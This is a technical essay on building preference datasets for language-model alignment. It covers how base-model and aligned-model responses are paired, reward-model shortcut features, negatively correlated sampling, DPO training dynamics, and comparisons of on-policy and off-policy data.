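Nik Khah and Bahreini also used each version of the models as a judge. They showed it 200 pairs of stories from the other model family, adjusted for length, and measured how its choices changed as one story became more predictable. The base OLMo-2 leaned slightly towards predictable stories, and training barely changed that. Zephyr leaned slightly the other way. Nik Khah and Bahreini estimate that training made the OLMo-2 and Zephyr judges at most 2.7 percentage points more likely to pick the more predictable story in an average pair. Because the judges are small models, the result is not direct evidence about human taste, but it suggests that these alignment recipes did not teach the models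 a strong preference for predictable fiction.

A reward model can also score unfamiliar text lower for reasons unrelated to the raters. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that reward models rank text from the model they were built on slightly higher than other reward models do. A developer who builds a reward model on an aligned model might therefore introduce a small preference for that model's style even if the human comparisons contain none.

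### When unusual responses are also flawed

In text written by language models, unusual phrasing is often a sign that something has gone wrong. Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Death of the Novel(ty)*, had 26 professional writers judge whether expressions in passages of fiction made sense on their own, fitted their context and were novel. The researchers separately measured how rare each expression's word sequences were in a large collection of text. In passages by two open models, OLMo and OLMo-2, expressions with rarer wording were less likely to fit their context, but human-written passages showed no such relationship.

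Pairing a flawed base-model response with a polished aligned one creates a problem, because the rater's choice combines judgments of the idea and its execution. Suppose raters' liking for unusual jokes adds 0.5 to a joke's score, and their dislike of garbled writing subtracts 2. An unusual but garbled joke then scores 1.5 points below a clean, familiar one, and raters choose it 18% of the time.

If every unusual joke in the data is garbled and every familiar one is clean, the reward model can learn only that the combination of unusual and garbled lowers the score by 1.5 points. It might attribute the whole penalty to the garbling or divide it equally between the two features. If it divides the penalty equally, it subtracts 0.75 points for being unusual and predicts that a clean, unusual joke will beat a clean, familiar one 32% of the time, when the true figure is 62%. Further training would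 then steer the language model away from unusual jokes that raters would have liked. More pairs of the same kind wouldn't correct this, because they fit both explanations equally well.

The reward model may also learn to recognise which model wrote each response. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, studied datasets in which one fixed model writes every chosen response and another writes every rejected one. If a stylistic feature $f$, such as bold headings, appears in a share $p_c$ of the chosen responses and $p_r$ of the rejected ones, then someone who looks only at that feature can guess the winner with accuracy

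$$\text{Acc}_f = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,\lvert p_c - p_r \rvert.$$

If bold headings appear in 90% of the aligned model's responses and 20% of the base model's, and the aligned model always wins, the winner can be identified from the headings alone 85% of the time. This shortcut works equally well in a dataset of a thousand pairs or a million.

In the experiments by Curci and colleagues, both writers were chat models, and the larger model's response counted as the better one without anyone judging it. On maths problems, features such as bold text and hash marks separated chosen from rejected responses perfectly for one pair of models and fairly well for another. These cues seem to have made training less useful. When the researchers applied DPO to a small OLMo-2 model, its average score on four benchmarks fell by 0.14 percentage points with data from single pairs of models, but rose by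 4.80 points with responses from many models, ranked by a model judge.

Base and aligned models usually differ in style more than two chat models do, so the shortcut is probably at least as easy to learn from mixed pairs. This is an inference, since Curci and colleagues tested no base models and collected no human choices. Raters would sometimes prefer the base model's response, which would make the source a less reliable guide to the outcome. But if the aligned model wins 97% of the time, the data will be nearly as one-sided as if the developer had automatically marked its response as preferred in every pair.

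### Pairing responses so that novelty and quality come apart

Changing the pairs can make these choices easier to interpret. The table continues the example, in which an unusual idea adds 0.5 points and garbled writing subtracts 2. A refined joke is one that an aligned model has cleaned up.

| First joke | Second joke | First joke's chance of winning | What the comparison measures |
|---|---|---|---|
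| Unusual, raw | Familiar, clean | 18% | Both effects together |
| Unusual, refined | Familiar, clean | 62% | The appeal of the unusual idea |
| Unusual, raw | Unusual, refined | 12% | The cost of the faults |
| Unusual, refined | Unusual, refined | Depends on the ideas | Which unusual ideas raters like |

Mixed pairs become useful again once the faults' effect on ratings is known from other pairs. If raw jokes score 2 points lower than their refined versions and 1.5 points lower than clean, familiar jokes, the unusual idea must be worth 0.5 points.

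Another option is to keep mixed pairs but match the two responses for quality. This requires a measure of quality that doesn't already penalise originality, which rules out an ordinary reward model if its training data had the same problem. Matching on length alone isn't enough. *Style over Substance* (2026) audited preferences between descriptions of emotion and predicted them using only which model wrote each response. This scored 65.5, compared with 56.1 for length alone and about 50 for guessing, and the pattern hardly changed among pairs of similar length. Balancing the data for length can also do harm. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites work in which it lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled errors on prompts where raters did want the longer answer.

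Comparing base-model responses only with each other removes the shortcut based on source, because marks of the base model's style are as common among the winners as among the losers. In the poetry contest, 10 of the 105 possible pairs of poems on a topic were between two base-model poems, so about six of the 60 comparisons for each question should have been of this kind. The published results combine them with the others. However, both responses in a raw base-model pair may be poor, and a rater's choice between two recipe fragments gives no information about humour.

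Refined pairs avoid this problem and put both ideas in similar prose. But they address a narrower question, since the same aligned model has rewritten both responses, which may have lost whatever it tends to remove. A developer would need to check that the rewritten jokes still differ in substance before paying raters to compare them.

A design from *JudgmentBench* (2026) could help with this check. Annotators judged the same pairs again after the responses had been regenerated so that the longer one became the shorter. A developer could do the same with polish, so that the more polished response became the less polished. In the example, the unusual joke has an 18% chance of winning when it is garbled and its rival is clean, and a 92% chance when the faults are reversed. These chances correspond to score gaps of −1.5 and 2.5, which average to 0.5, the value of the idea. But the swap works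 only if rewriting changes nothing except polish. *JudgmentBench* warns of a similar problem with length, because regenerating a response can also change its quality.

### Asking about originality separately

A developer can also ask raters about originality and preference separately. People judged the two differently in West and Potts's contests, where the base model won every contest for originality but only one for preference. With separate ratings, the developer can decide how much originality should count, such as more for a short story than for medical advice.

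A rating for originality alone could reward nonsense, so it should be paired with a rating for sense. Saakyan and colleagues count an expression as creative only if a rater finds it novel, meaningful on its own and suitable in context. In their data, the quarter of expressions with the rarest wording failed this standard in about 91% of judgments. Automatically measuring how rare the wording is, therefore, is a poor substitute for asking people. Ordinary wording can also succeed. One writer praised the phrase "Even when you're here, you're not here" for showing emotional distance.

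Only 3% of the professional writers' novelty judgments went to expressions they had marked as meaningless, and 5% to ones they thought didn't fit. This suggests that experts can tell a good idea from an error, although the study didn't give the same passages to ordinary crowd workers.

Experts may also value novelty more than crowd workers do. Saakyan and colleagues report that novelty ratings from a language model agreed with expert writers' preferences in a separate dataset, whereas in the poetry contest, originality had almost no link to crowd workers' preferences. The texts and methods were different, so the contrast is only suggestive. For a direct comparison, both groups would need to judge the same poems from base and aligned models.

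But experts don't always agree on what is novel. The writers' agreement on novelty in the study was 0.78, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what two raters would reach by tossing coins. They marked only 7% of expressions as novel, so they mostly agreed on what wasn't. Two people who each marked 7% of expressions at random would score about 0.74. A developer who wants reliable novelty ratings would need several experts per response, which is expensive. Saakyan and colleagues paid each writer about $100 for ten passages of roughly 400 words.

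Language models are cheaper, but the quality of their judgments depends heavily on the model and the wording. Nik Khah and Bahreini tested their judges on stories paired with the same words in random order. When asked which text was "better", every judge reliably chose the real story. When asked which was "more creative", both base models still passed, but all the aligned versions failed, and Zephyr after supervised fine-tuning chose the scrambled words 87% of the time. The frontier models tested by Saakyan and colleagues identified novel expressions much better than chance, but struggled to spot ones that didn't fit their context. A developer who uses a model to rate originality should therefore include some scrambled text as a check and have people judge whether the writing makes sense.

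### Rating whole sets

Raters can overlook repetition when they score responses one at a time, even if each score is sound. If a model writes the same excellent joke four times, each copy deserves a high score, just as Llama-Instruct's poems about sleep could win despite their shared opening. Raters can judge variety directly if they see two sets of four responses and choose the set they prefer. They would then choose four different jokes over four versions of the police report joke, if the quality were similar.

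Raters should judge which set of responses is more useful, which for a creative prompt might mean the set most likely to contain something they would use. Zhang and colleagues asked their annotators how different the responses were, but that question alone would favour a set with three good jokes and a recipe fragment.

Choosing between sets takes longer, since the rater has to read eight responses to make one judgment. The result doesn't show which response led the rater to prefer a set, so it can't directly replace the comparisons that train an ordinary reward model. But once raters have read both sets, they can quickly pick the best response in each. Each pick gives three ordinary comparisons, all between responses from the same source, in addition to the judgment about variety.

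## What candidate pools have contained and what widening them does

Some of the earliest preference data for language models consisted of base-model text, because there were no aligned models yet. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler et al., 2019) used a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. In two of its tasks, raters read four continuations sampled from the model for the start of a book passage, then picked the most positive one or, in the other task, the most vividly descriptive one. The researchers had trained the model further on books, but only to predict the next token, so it was still a base model. About 5,000 comparisons were enough to change the model's style.

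The task suited a base model because it was to continue a passage, which base models already do. Ziegler and colleagues weren't aiming for variety, and they sampled at a temperature below 1 to get better text, which made the samples somewhat less varied.

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, had people chat with a model and choose between two replies at each turn. For the first 44,000 or so helpfulness comparisons, the replies came from a 52-billion-parameter model with no preference training. The developers, at the AI company Anthropic, had made it by context distillation, in which they gave a base model a long prompt of example conversations with a helpful assistant, then trained it to behave the same way without the prompt. The result was close to a base model with a few-shot prompt. They used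 this model because it was the only one they had when the project began.

When Bai and colleagues began collecting comparisons of replies from preference-trained models, they noted that preference training lowers the entropy of a model's output and could make the data less varied. They therefore showed raters replies from several model snapshots, taken at different points in training, at the same time.

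They also tested two assistants trained on the same number of comparisons. One learned only from the early comparisons, which used unfiltered near-base replies. The other learned from an equal mix of three sets: the early comparisons, a set in which a reward model had picked the best of several samples from the context-distilled model, and a set from preference-trained models. Raters preferred the second assistant. Its mix contained better replies as well as more varied ones, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of variety. It does suggest that unfiltered near-base replies make a poor pool on their own, although the better mix still included them.

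### Pools of many aligned models

Developers now often build synthetic preference data by having many aligned models answer each prompt and a language model judge the answers. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) used 30 open-weight models from 12 families, including Qwen 3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3. To add variety, it assigned each model one of three principles at random for each prompt: helpfulness, truthfulness or honesty.

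Many of these families come in both base and aligned versions, so the family names don't show whether the pool included a base model. It's unlikely, because the principles are instructions and a base model can't be relied on to follow them.

*TaP* (Jin, Shen and colleagues, 2025) went further, using 65 models with between 0.5 and 236 billion parameters to answer prompts in Chinese. The pool appears to contain no base models, because nearly all the model names have a label such as "chat" or "instruct" and none has a label for a base version. A few of the smaller models had only supervised fine-tuning, which may leave them with slightly more variety than models that also had preference training.

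Even researchers who train base models may use aligned models to write the candidates. In *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs*, Haldar, Xing and Song (2026) started from base versions of Qwen, Llama and Gemma so that differences after training would reflect the training method. Five instruction-tuned models wrote all the responses, and a reward model ranked them. The base models therefore learned from responses that they might rarely have written themselves. The researchers kept only rankings in which neighbouring responses had clearly different scores. This makes the labels more reliable but discards close comparisons between good responses, where a rater's taste would matter most.

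### Choosing a few responses from many

A set of 65 responses contains 2,080 possible pairs, far too many to judge for every prompt. Jin and colleagues embedded the responses, grouped them into five clusters, and took one response from each, which left ten pairs. They chose the response nearest the centre of each cluster, except in the cluster containing GPT-4's response, where they always chose that response to guarantee at least one good candidate.

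Clustering can protect uncommon answers. Suppose 60 of 65 replies to a grieving user are secular and five are religious. Five replies picked at random would include at least one religious reply 34% of the time. If the religious replies form their own cluster, picking a reply from every cluster guarantees that one is included.

The same procedure could let a few good base-model responses into a pool that aligned models dominate. This is an inference, since TaP apparently had no base models to test it on, and there is an obvious way for it to fail. The clustering method, K-means, looks for the grouping that minimises

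$$\sum_{c=1}^{5} \sum_{i \in c} \lVert e_i - \mu_c \rVert^2,$$

where $e_i$ is the embedding of response $i$ and $\mu_c$ is the average embedding in cluster $c$. Nothing in this formula measures quality. Imagine 20 similar jokes, each 0.1 from their average, and one recipe fragment at a distance of 1. Splitting the jokes into smaller clusters can reduce the total by at most 0.2, while giving the fragment its own cluster reduces it by about 0.95. The fragment would therefore get a place before a second version of the joke did.

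A developer would need to remove unusable base-model responses before clustering. Taking the response nearest each cluster's centre also tends to miss a single original joke in a loose cluster of ordinary ones. Choosing the best-rated response in each cluster might work better, provided originality didn't lower the rating.

Melikidze and colleagues instead chose pairs by predicted reward. Their reward model gave each response a score, with a margin of uncertainty based on how much several small networks disagreed about the response. Suppose it scores aligned joke A at 2.0 ± 0.3, aligned joke B at 1.8 ± 0.3, and base-model joke C at 0 ± 2. C's wide margin would be expected if the reward model had seen little base-model text. Applying the Bradley-Terry formula to the ends of these margins gives, for each pair, a range for the probability that one joke beats the other.

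| Pair | Lowest chance that the first joke wins | Highest chance that the first joke wins | Width of the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 40% | 69% | 29 points |
| A and C | 43% | 99% | 56 points |
| B and C | 38% | 98% | 61 points |

One method in the study, InfoMax, picks the pair with the widest range, here B and C. Another, DeltaUCB, picks the pair with the highest possible chance of a win, here A and C. Both would show the annotator the base-model joke, but DeltaUCB would choose it as a likely loser. If the joke turned out to be good, the annotator's choice would correct the reward model. If most base-model responses were bad, the reward model would soon rate them low with confidence, and DeltaUCB would keep using them as easy losers.

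DeltaUCB and a related method that also looks for large gaps in quality gave the best overall results in the study. The pipeline matched or beat earlier approaches with as little as a sixth of the annotated data. This seems to conflict with the earlier argument that a reward model learns most from close comparisons. But the annotator was a language model, and the tests covered maths, instruction following, truthfulness, general chat and reward-model accuracy, so a model could improve on all of them while its jokes became more alike.

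Using models as annotators may also hide the disagreements that a varied pool is meant to reveal. Jin and colleagues found that on 300 pairs of responses, three doctoral students agreed with one another 77% to 80% of the time, while six language models agreed 90% to 96% of the time. Some of the extra disagreement among the students may be error, but some is probably a difference in taste.

### What people prefer and what models write

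Adding models widens a pool only if the models write different things. The Community Alignment study, by Zhang and colleagues (a different team from the one behind Verbalized Sampling), tested how much models' responses differ. The researchers surveyed nationally representative samples of 3,000 people in each of five countries: the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India.

Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as a request for productivity tips or a funny wedding toast, and chose one of four short responses to each. One was the default response from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The same model wrote the other three when prompted for different values, and the researchers picked them by hand so that two took opposite positions and one was balanced.

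Most of the prompts used one of two scales from the World Values Survey, an international study. One scale runs from traditional values, such as religion, family and respect for authority, to secular-rational values, which favour reason and individual choice. The other runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, such as autonomy and tolerance. The researchers scored each choice 0 if it was traditional or survival, 0.5 if it was balanced, and 1 if it was secular-rational or self-expression, then averaged each person's scores on each scale.

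Preferences varied widely within every country but followed a similar pattern across countries. The researchers then ran the same prompts on 21 open and commercial models and had GPT-4o classify the responses. In English, nearly all the models' average scores fell on the secular-rational and self-expression side. The region the models covered contained only 41% of people's scores.

That figure is less reliable than it seems, because each person's score rests on few choices. If the prompts divided evenly between the two scales, each person saw about seven on each. The main analysis also excludes every choice of the default response, which Americans picked 61% of the time, so a typical American score may rest on about three choices. Scores based on three random choices would vary around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.24. Some of the spread among people is therefore chance, whereas each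 model's score averages over every prompt.

The popularity of the default response is a reason for caution about widening a pool. Given four responses, three of them written to represent different values, people in the United States, Italy (53%), France (51%) and Brazil (45%) picked the default far more often than the 25% expected by chance. Only in India was the share closer to chance, at 35%. The default often shared a position with one of the other three, so people who picked it weren't simply voting for conventional values. But many people were content with the default, and the benefit of a wider pool lies in what it reveals about the people who weren't.

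### Negatively correlated sampling

Responses sampled separately are independent of one another. In negatively correlated sampling, a response of one kind makes others of that kind less likely to appear in the same set. Zhang and colleagues did this by prompting a model to "Generate four responses that represent diverse values." The model writes all four in a single output, as with the plain lists described earlier, but with an instruction about how they should differ. The prompt doesn't name the values that the researchers measured.

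With separate sampling, an average of 15% of four-response sets across models contained at least one response expressing traditional values, and 30% contained at least one expressing survival values. Negatively correlated sampling raised these averages to 60% and 53%. Changing the temperature did not reliably have the same effect, since more randomness in word choice didn't consistently produce a wider range of values.

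The name suggests that the improvement comes from avoiding repeats, but that can't explain most of it. If each response has probability $p$ of being traditional, four independent responses include at least one traditional response with probability

$$1-(1-p)^4.$$

If $p$ stays fixed, the probability that a set contains a traditional response can be at most $4p$, or 1 if $4p$ exceeds 1. It reaches this maximum when no set contains two traditional responses unless every set already has one. The maximum is at most 1.46 times the probability under independence, a ratio reached at $p = 0.25$. So negative correlation alone could have raised 15% to no more than 22%, and 30% to no more than 44%. The rest of the increase must come from the request for diverse values, which makes uncommon responses more frequent.

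Asking for diverse values may add little variety to responses to a creative prompt, such as a request for coffee jokes, because the jokes are more likely to lack variety in form than in values.

The language of a prompt can also change which values appear. Models leaned less towards secular-rational and self-expression values in French, Italian and Portuguese than in English, and some leaned the opposite way in Hindi. For example, when introducing Wikipedia, Llama 3.1 8B mentioned civic engagement and inclusivity in English but stressed free access and saving time in Hindi. The researchers suggest that generating responses in one language and translating them into another could add further variety, but they did not test this.

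### Three sources of candidates compared

To test whether the wider pools improved training, Zhang and colleagues built three versions of the data using prompts from PRISM, a preference dataset.

- **Repeated sampling** used four separate responses from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct.
- **Several models** used PRISM's original responses, which came from 21 models. These were not the same 21 as in the comparison with human preferences.
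- **Negatively correlated sampling** used four responses written together by Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct.

GPT-4o then acted as a rater with a fixed preference in each run. In one run it always chose the most traditional of the four responses, in another the most secular-rational, and so on for all four values. The researchers trained two aligned Llama models (8 and 70 billion parameters) on each version of the data.

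They used four learning methods. In prompt steering, the model is given ten prompts with their chosen responses. Two others were DPO and supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses. In the fourth, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model writes several new responses to a prompt and learns to favour those that score above the group's average. GPT-4o scored each new response by comparing it with one from the dataset. DPO and GRPO both came after supervised fine-tuning.

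The table shows how often GPT-4o judged the trained model's responses closer to the target value than the original model's. Each figure is an average over the four values and both model sizes, and 50% means no change.

| Learning method | Repeated sampling | Several models | Negatively correlated sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt steering | 50% | 52% | 60% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 51% | 55% | 69% |
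| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 55% | 58% | 81% |
| Fine-tuning, then GRPO | 53% | 56% | 75% |

Moving from one model to 21 added two to four percentage points, while having a single model write all four responses together added 10 to 26. When four candidates express much the same values, the choice between them probably depends on trivial differences, as with the near-identical coffee jokes, or on chance when GPT-4o reports a tie.

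Results varied around these averages. With DPO, the win rate for traditional values was 49% with repeated sampling, 55% with several models and 81% with negatively correlated sampling. For self-expression values, which models already favour, the corresponding rates were 63%, 62% and 91%. An exception to the overall pattern occurred when prompt steering was used to move the 8B model towards survival values. Negatively correlated sampling then reached only 43%, below the 49% from several models.

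The GRPO results are not entirely comparable, because the penalty for moving away from the original model varied in strength. It was often stronger for the two ordinary datasets, where training could otherwise make a model collapse into refusals. With a weak penalty, models trained on the 21-model data answered "no" to almost everything. The DPO results are easier to compare, since the penalty was the same in all but one setting.

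In all of these runs, GPT-4o rather than a person chose the preferred responses, and it also judged the trained models. Using the same rater throughout is a reasonable way to isolate the effect of the candidates, but it makes the task easier than real data collection, where people disagree, change their minds and care about several things at once. GPT-4o matched the researchers' labels 86% of the time on the scale from traditional to secular-rational values, and 78% on the other scale. The experiment also measured variety in values, which is what the prompt for negatively correlated sampling is written to produce, so it doesn't show that the same method would help a model learn other kinds of preference, such as a taste for dry humour.

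The researchers later collected human preferences in their Community Alignment dataset, which has 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 annotators in the same five countries. In the first turn of each conversation, annotators saw three responses written together and one default response, and in later turns they saw four written together. The instructions told them to follow their own opinions rather than guess what a company might want.

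For each of 2,582 prompts, at least ten people judged the same responses, which helps separate real differences in taste from one person's careless click. Annotators also explained 44% of their choices, so a developer can sometimes tell whether they liked a response's idea or just its wording. But every conversation used the new sampling method, so the dataset can't be used to measure how much better it is than one collected from ordinary samples of the same model.

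### Where base-model responses might fit

The Community Alignment results suggest that adding aligned models to a pool may add little variety if the models resemble one another. Extending this to base models is an inference, because the study did not test one as a separate source. The results also concern values more than style or subject matter, where 65 models might differ more. Still, the number of models in a pool is a poor guide to how many kinds of answer it contains.

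A base model might be a more useful addition than another aligned model because it has not had the training that made the others alike. But if responses are selected at random, raters will rarely see those from a single added model. If a developer adds one base model to a pool of 30 and draws two responses for each prompt, only about one pair in 16 will include a base-model response. If a third of the base model's responses are usable, about one pair in 47 will include a usable one. To show raters more of them, the developer would have to reserve a place for the base model, or filter its responses and then cluster the pool.

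Negatively correlated sampling is a strong alternative to sampling from a base model, since it needs no base model and very little filtering. Zhang and colleagues conclude that models have learned about a wide range of values but express only some of them by default. Where that is true, asking for the missing values is simpler than searching for them in base-model text. Collectors who don't know what to ask for could read a few hundred base-model samples, note the kinds of answer the aligned model never gives, and ask it for those.

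TaP, ActiveUltraFeedback and the Community Alignment study don't show whether base-model samples would improve a pool, because none of their main comparisons isolates that change. The three-source experiment could test this by adding a version of the data that keeps the same prompts but replaces one of the four aligned responses with a base-model response that has passed a quality check. A second new version would fill the same slot with an extra response from negatively correlated sampling, to show whether the base model offers anything that a better prompt doesn't.

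People would have to make the choices, since the question is whether they want what the base model adds. How often they picked the base-model response would be a weak measure of success, because a religious reply that only one user in ten prefers would lose most of its comparisons, yet those comparisons could be the only ones in the dataset that reveal the preference. A better measure would be whether a reward model trained on the wider pool better predicts these users' choices on new prompts, with responses from models that contributed nothing to the training data.

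## What a model learns from responses it would rarely write

An aligned model would rarely write most of what its base model writes. If a user requests a coffee joke, the aligned model is unlikely to answer with a recipe fragment, but it is also unlikely to write a good joke about cold brew taking a gap year. Researchers call responses on-policy when they come from the model in training and off-policy when they come from another model. *SIMPLEMIX* (Li and Khashabi, 2025) also counts responses as on-policy if they come from the fine-tuned model that preference training starts from. The base model precedes that fine-tuned model, so its samples are off-policy even for an aligned model built on it.

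### Training a reward model and training with DPO

A reward model can learn from a comparison whether or not the language model would have written either response. But the language model then learns only from its own responses, which limits what it can learn from base-model samples.

Suppose raters love the gap year joke and the reward model learns to score it highly. If the language model tells it on 1% of attempts and writes 16 responses to a prompt at each training step, the joke will turn up in about 15% of steps. At 0.1% of attempts, it will turn up in fewer than 2% of steps. A broader preference, such as one for dry humour, has more chances to take effect because it applies to any dry joke the model writes. The reward model must also score the language model's own responses accurately, which is harder if its training data looked very different from them.

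DPO avoids this limit because it can make a collected response more likely even if the model would almost never have written it. It also makes the rejected response less likely. Nearly all the experiments below train language models directly on pairs, so they show little about how well a reward model learns from base-model text.

### The DPO loss

For a prompt $x$ with chosen response $y_c$ and rejected response $y_r$, the DPO loss, which Rafailov and colleagues derived, is

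$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right),$$

averaged over all the pairs. Each fraction compares a response's probability now with its probability under the reference model. The loss falls when the chosen response gains on the rejected one, even if both have become less likely than they were.

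Each training step changes the model in the direction

$$\beta\, w\, \big[\nabla \log \pi(y_c \mid x) - \nabla \log \pi(y_r \mid x)\big], \qquad w = \sigma(\hat{r}_r - \hat{r}_c),$$

where $\hat{r} = \beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ is the score that the model implicitly gives a response. The part in brackets pushes the chosen response up and the rejected one down. The weight $w$ is the chance, according to those scores, that the rejected response should have won.

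At the start of training the model is identical to its reference, so $w$ is one half for every pair, however easy the choice was for the rater. As training proceeds, $w$ shrinks slowly. With $\beta = 0.1$, it reaches 0.1 only when the ratio of the chosen response's probability to the rejected one's has grown by a factor of $9^{10}$, or about 3.5 billion. If each response has 100 tokens, this means the probability of every token must change by roughly 11%, up in the chosen response and down in the rejected one.

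*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) shows that a response becomes more likely if raters prefer it more often than the model's current scores predict, and less likely if they prefer it less often. Since the scores initially predict an even split, a religious reply that only one rater in ten prefers to a secular one will become rarer. A developer who wants the model to keep that reply for the people who like it can't simply pool everyone's votes.

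### An example with three jokes

Suppose an aligned model gives one of three responses when asked for a coffee joke. It tells a typical joke 90% of the time, an unusual but good one 9% of the time, and a poor draft of the kind a base model writes 1% of the time. Each response has a logit, a raw score that the model turns into a probability by exponentiating it and dividing by the sum of the three exponentials.

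If a training step raises the winner's logit by 0.5 and lowers the loser's by 0.5, the probabilities change as follows.

| Winner | Loser | Typical joke | Unusual joke | Poor draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | 90.0% | 9.0% | 1.0% |
| Typical joke | Poor draft | 93.9% | 5.7% | 0.4% |
| Unusual joke | Typical joke | 77.5% | 21.1% | 1.4% |
| Unusual joke | Poor draft | 85.4% | 14.1% | 0.6% |
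| Typical joke | Unusual joke | 95.8% | 3.5% | 0.6% |

When a rater prefers the typical joke to the poor draft, training lowers the unusual joke's probability by over a third, even though no rater saw that joke. The typical joke gains 3.9 percentage points, but the draft's probability was only 1%, so most of the gain must come from the unusual joke. A developer who pairs raw base-model text with aligned text will collect many comparisons like this one.

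If the unusual joke beats the typical one, its probability more than doubles. The base model's variety would be useful here, provided the unusual joke is good enough to win and typicality bias doesn't turn the vote in favor of the typical one.

Pan and colleagues state a theorem that seems to contradict the example. Under the theorem, a good response keeps the same probability if it never appears in a comparison. But probabilities must add up to 1, so this can hold only if the winning response gains exactly as much probability as the losing one loses. The theorem's practical lesson still applies to the example. If raters don't see the unusual joke, its logit never changes, and the model doesn't learn that the joke is good.

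The example is much simpler than real training. A real model writes a joke one token at a time, and the probabilities of all its responses depend on the same parameters, so training on one joke also changes the probability of similar ones. Training also takes many steps of varying size, over many prompts, with raters who disagree.

In the example the winner always becomes more likely, but this isn't guaranteed in practice. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) describes how DPO can move probability away from the preferred response, sometimes to responses with the opposite meaning. The risk is greatest when the two responses in a pair are similar in the model's internal representations. A raw draft and its refined version share an idea and probably much of their wording, so such pairs may be safer for training a reward model than for DPO. *Unintentional Unalignment* also gives a similarity score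 for finding risky pairs, and removing those pairs prevented the problem in its tests.

### Pushing down unlikely text

In the three-joke example, the typical joke gains probability partly because it wins, but it can also gain when it isn't in the comparison. Real chosen and rejected responses usually diverge after a few words. After that, training lowers the probability of the rejected text in contexts that the chosen text never reaches.

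Suppose a training step only pushes down the poor draft. A gradient step on the draft's log-probability lowers the draft's logit and raises every other logit in proportion to that response's current probability. With a step size of 0.5, the typical joke's logit rises by 0.45 and the unusual joke's by only 0.045. The typical joke ends up at 93.4% and the unusual one at 6.2%. If the step had lowered only the draft's logit, both jokes would have gained probability and their ratio would have stayed at ten to one.

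Pushing down the typical joke with the same step size has a much milder effect. The typical joke falls to 89.2%, and the unusual one rises to 9.8%.

This concentration of probability on the most likely response is called the squeezing effect. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) analyses it within a wider account of how single training updates change a model's behaviour. *SPS* (2026) extends the argument from single tokens to whole sequences. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) traces the effect in models that handle both images and text to "easy negatives", for which the loss is already small. DPO's weight $w$ shrinks for these pairs, but often not enough to prevent the rejected response from having a large, noisy influence.

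A recipe fragment rejected in favor of a polished joke is likely to become an easy negative soon after training starts. Applying these results to base-model drafts is an inference, but the mechanism depends only on how unlikely the rejected text is, and an aligned model is very unlikely to write anything like a poor base-model draft.

Removing all rejected responses might also do harm. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) separates DPO into learning from chosen responses and from rejected ones. Its results suggest rejected responses may help explain why DPO generalises better than supervised fine-tuning. A developer worried about squeezing could keep rejected responses but choose ones the model often writes.

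### On-policy and off-policy data compared

Li and Khashabi compared off-policy and on-policy preference data while keeping the training method fixed. Their off-policy pairs came from UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 60,000 prompts with responses from many models, ranging from GPT-4 to small open ones. Their on-policy pairs came from the model they were about to train. They used a reward model to choose the preferred response in both kinds of pairs. They evaluated the trained models on AlpacaEval 2.0, which uses a model judge to compare each response with one from GPT-4-turbo. The score is a win rate adjusted for length.

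For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on-policy data outperformed off-policy data by 5.7 percentage points on maths and 7.0 on coding, but off-policy data did better by 2.9 points on creative writing and 3.3 on personal recommendations. This is encouraging for using base-model samples on creative prompts, though the gaps are small and the off-policy text came from a pool of aligned models, not base models.

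An even mixture of the two did better than either alone. Averaged over two preference datasets, the gain was 6.0 points for a Tülu 3 model and 3.0 for the Llama model.

Li and Khashabi wondered whether the mixture helped because it was more varied, so they tried making the on-policy responses more varied instead. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which scored 24.4% before this training. Higher rewards are better.

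| Source of the pairs | Win rate | Average reward of the responses |
|---|---|---|
| On-policy, temperature 1 | 26.9% | −9.4 |
| On-policy, temperature 3 | 26.2% | −10.8 |
| On-policy, prompted for different answers | 21.4% | −10.8 |
| Even mixture of on-policy and off-policy | 29.4% | −3.4 |

More variety lowered quality and made the trained model worse. The mixture's responses were much better as well as more varied, so its advantage may come mainly from quality. Raw base-model text would add variety but lower the average reward. Filtering might help, since Li and Khashabi got further gains by keeping only the 40% of off-policy pairs with the highest total reward.

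The poor result for prompting matters when collecting varied candidates from an aligned model. The model may write a joke when asked for something different but rarely write it in answer to the plain request. DPO normally trains on the plain request, so the joke is partly off-policy even though the model wrote it. Training can still work, as it did in the Community Alignment experiment, where DPO performed well with responses that a model wrote to represent diverse values.

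Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, found that whether on-policy or off-policy data works better depends on the model. They also took their off-policy responses from UltraFeedback, and they labelled both kinds of data with a small preference model. The table shows the change in AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate after one round of DPO.

| Model at the start of the round | Starting win rate | Change with off-policy data | Change with on-policy data |
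|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 24.6% | +3.1 | +9.5 |
| Zephyr after supervised fine-tuning | 8.1% | +12.7 | +5.6 |
| The same Zephyr after a round of off-policy DPO | 20.8% | +3.0 | +12.5 |
| Phi-2 | 5.8% | +0.2 | −1.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 5.4% | +1.8 | −0.6 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 1.8% | −0.5 | −0.8 |

Weaker models did better with off-policy data, and stronger ones with their own responses. Sun and colleagues suggest that a model first needs varied data, to learn what kinds of response earn high rewards, and later needs good data.

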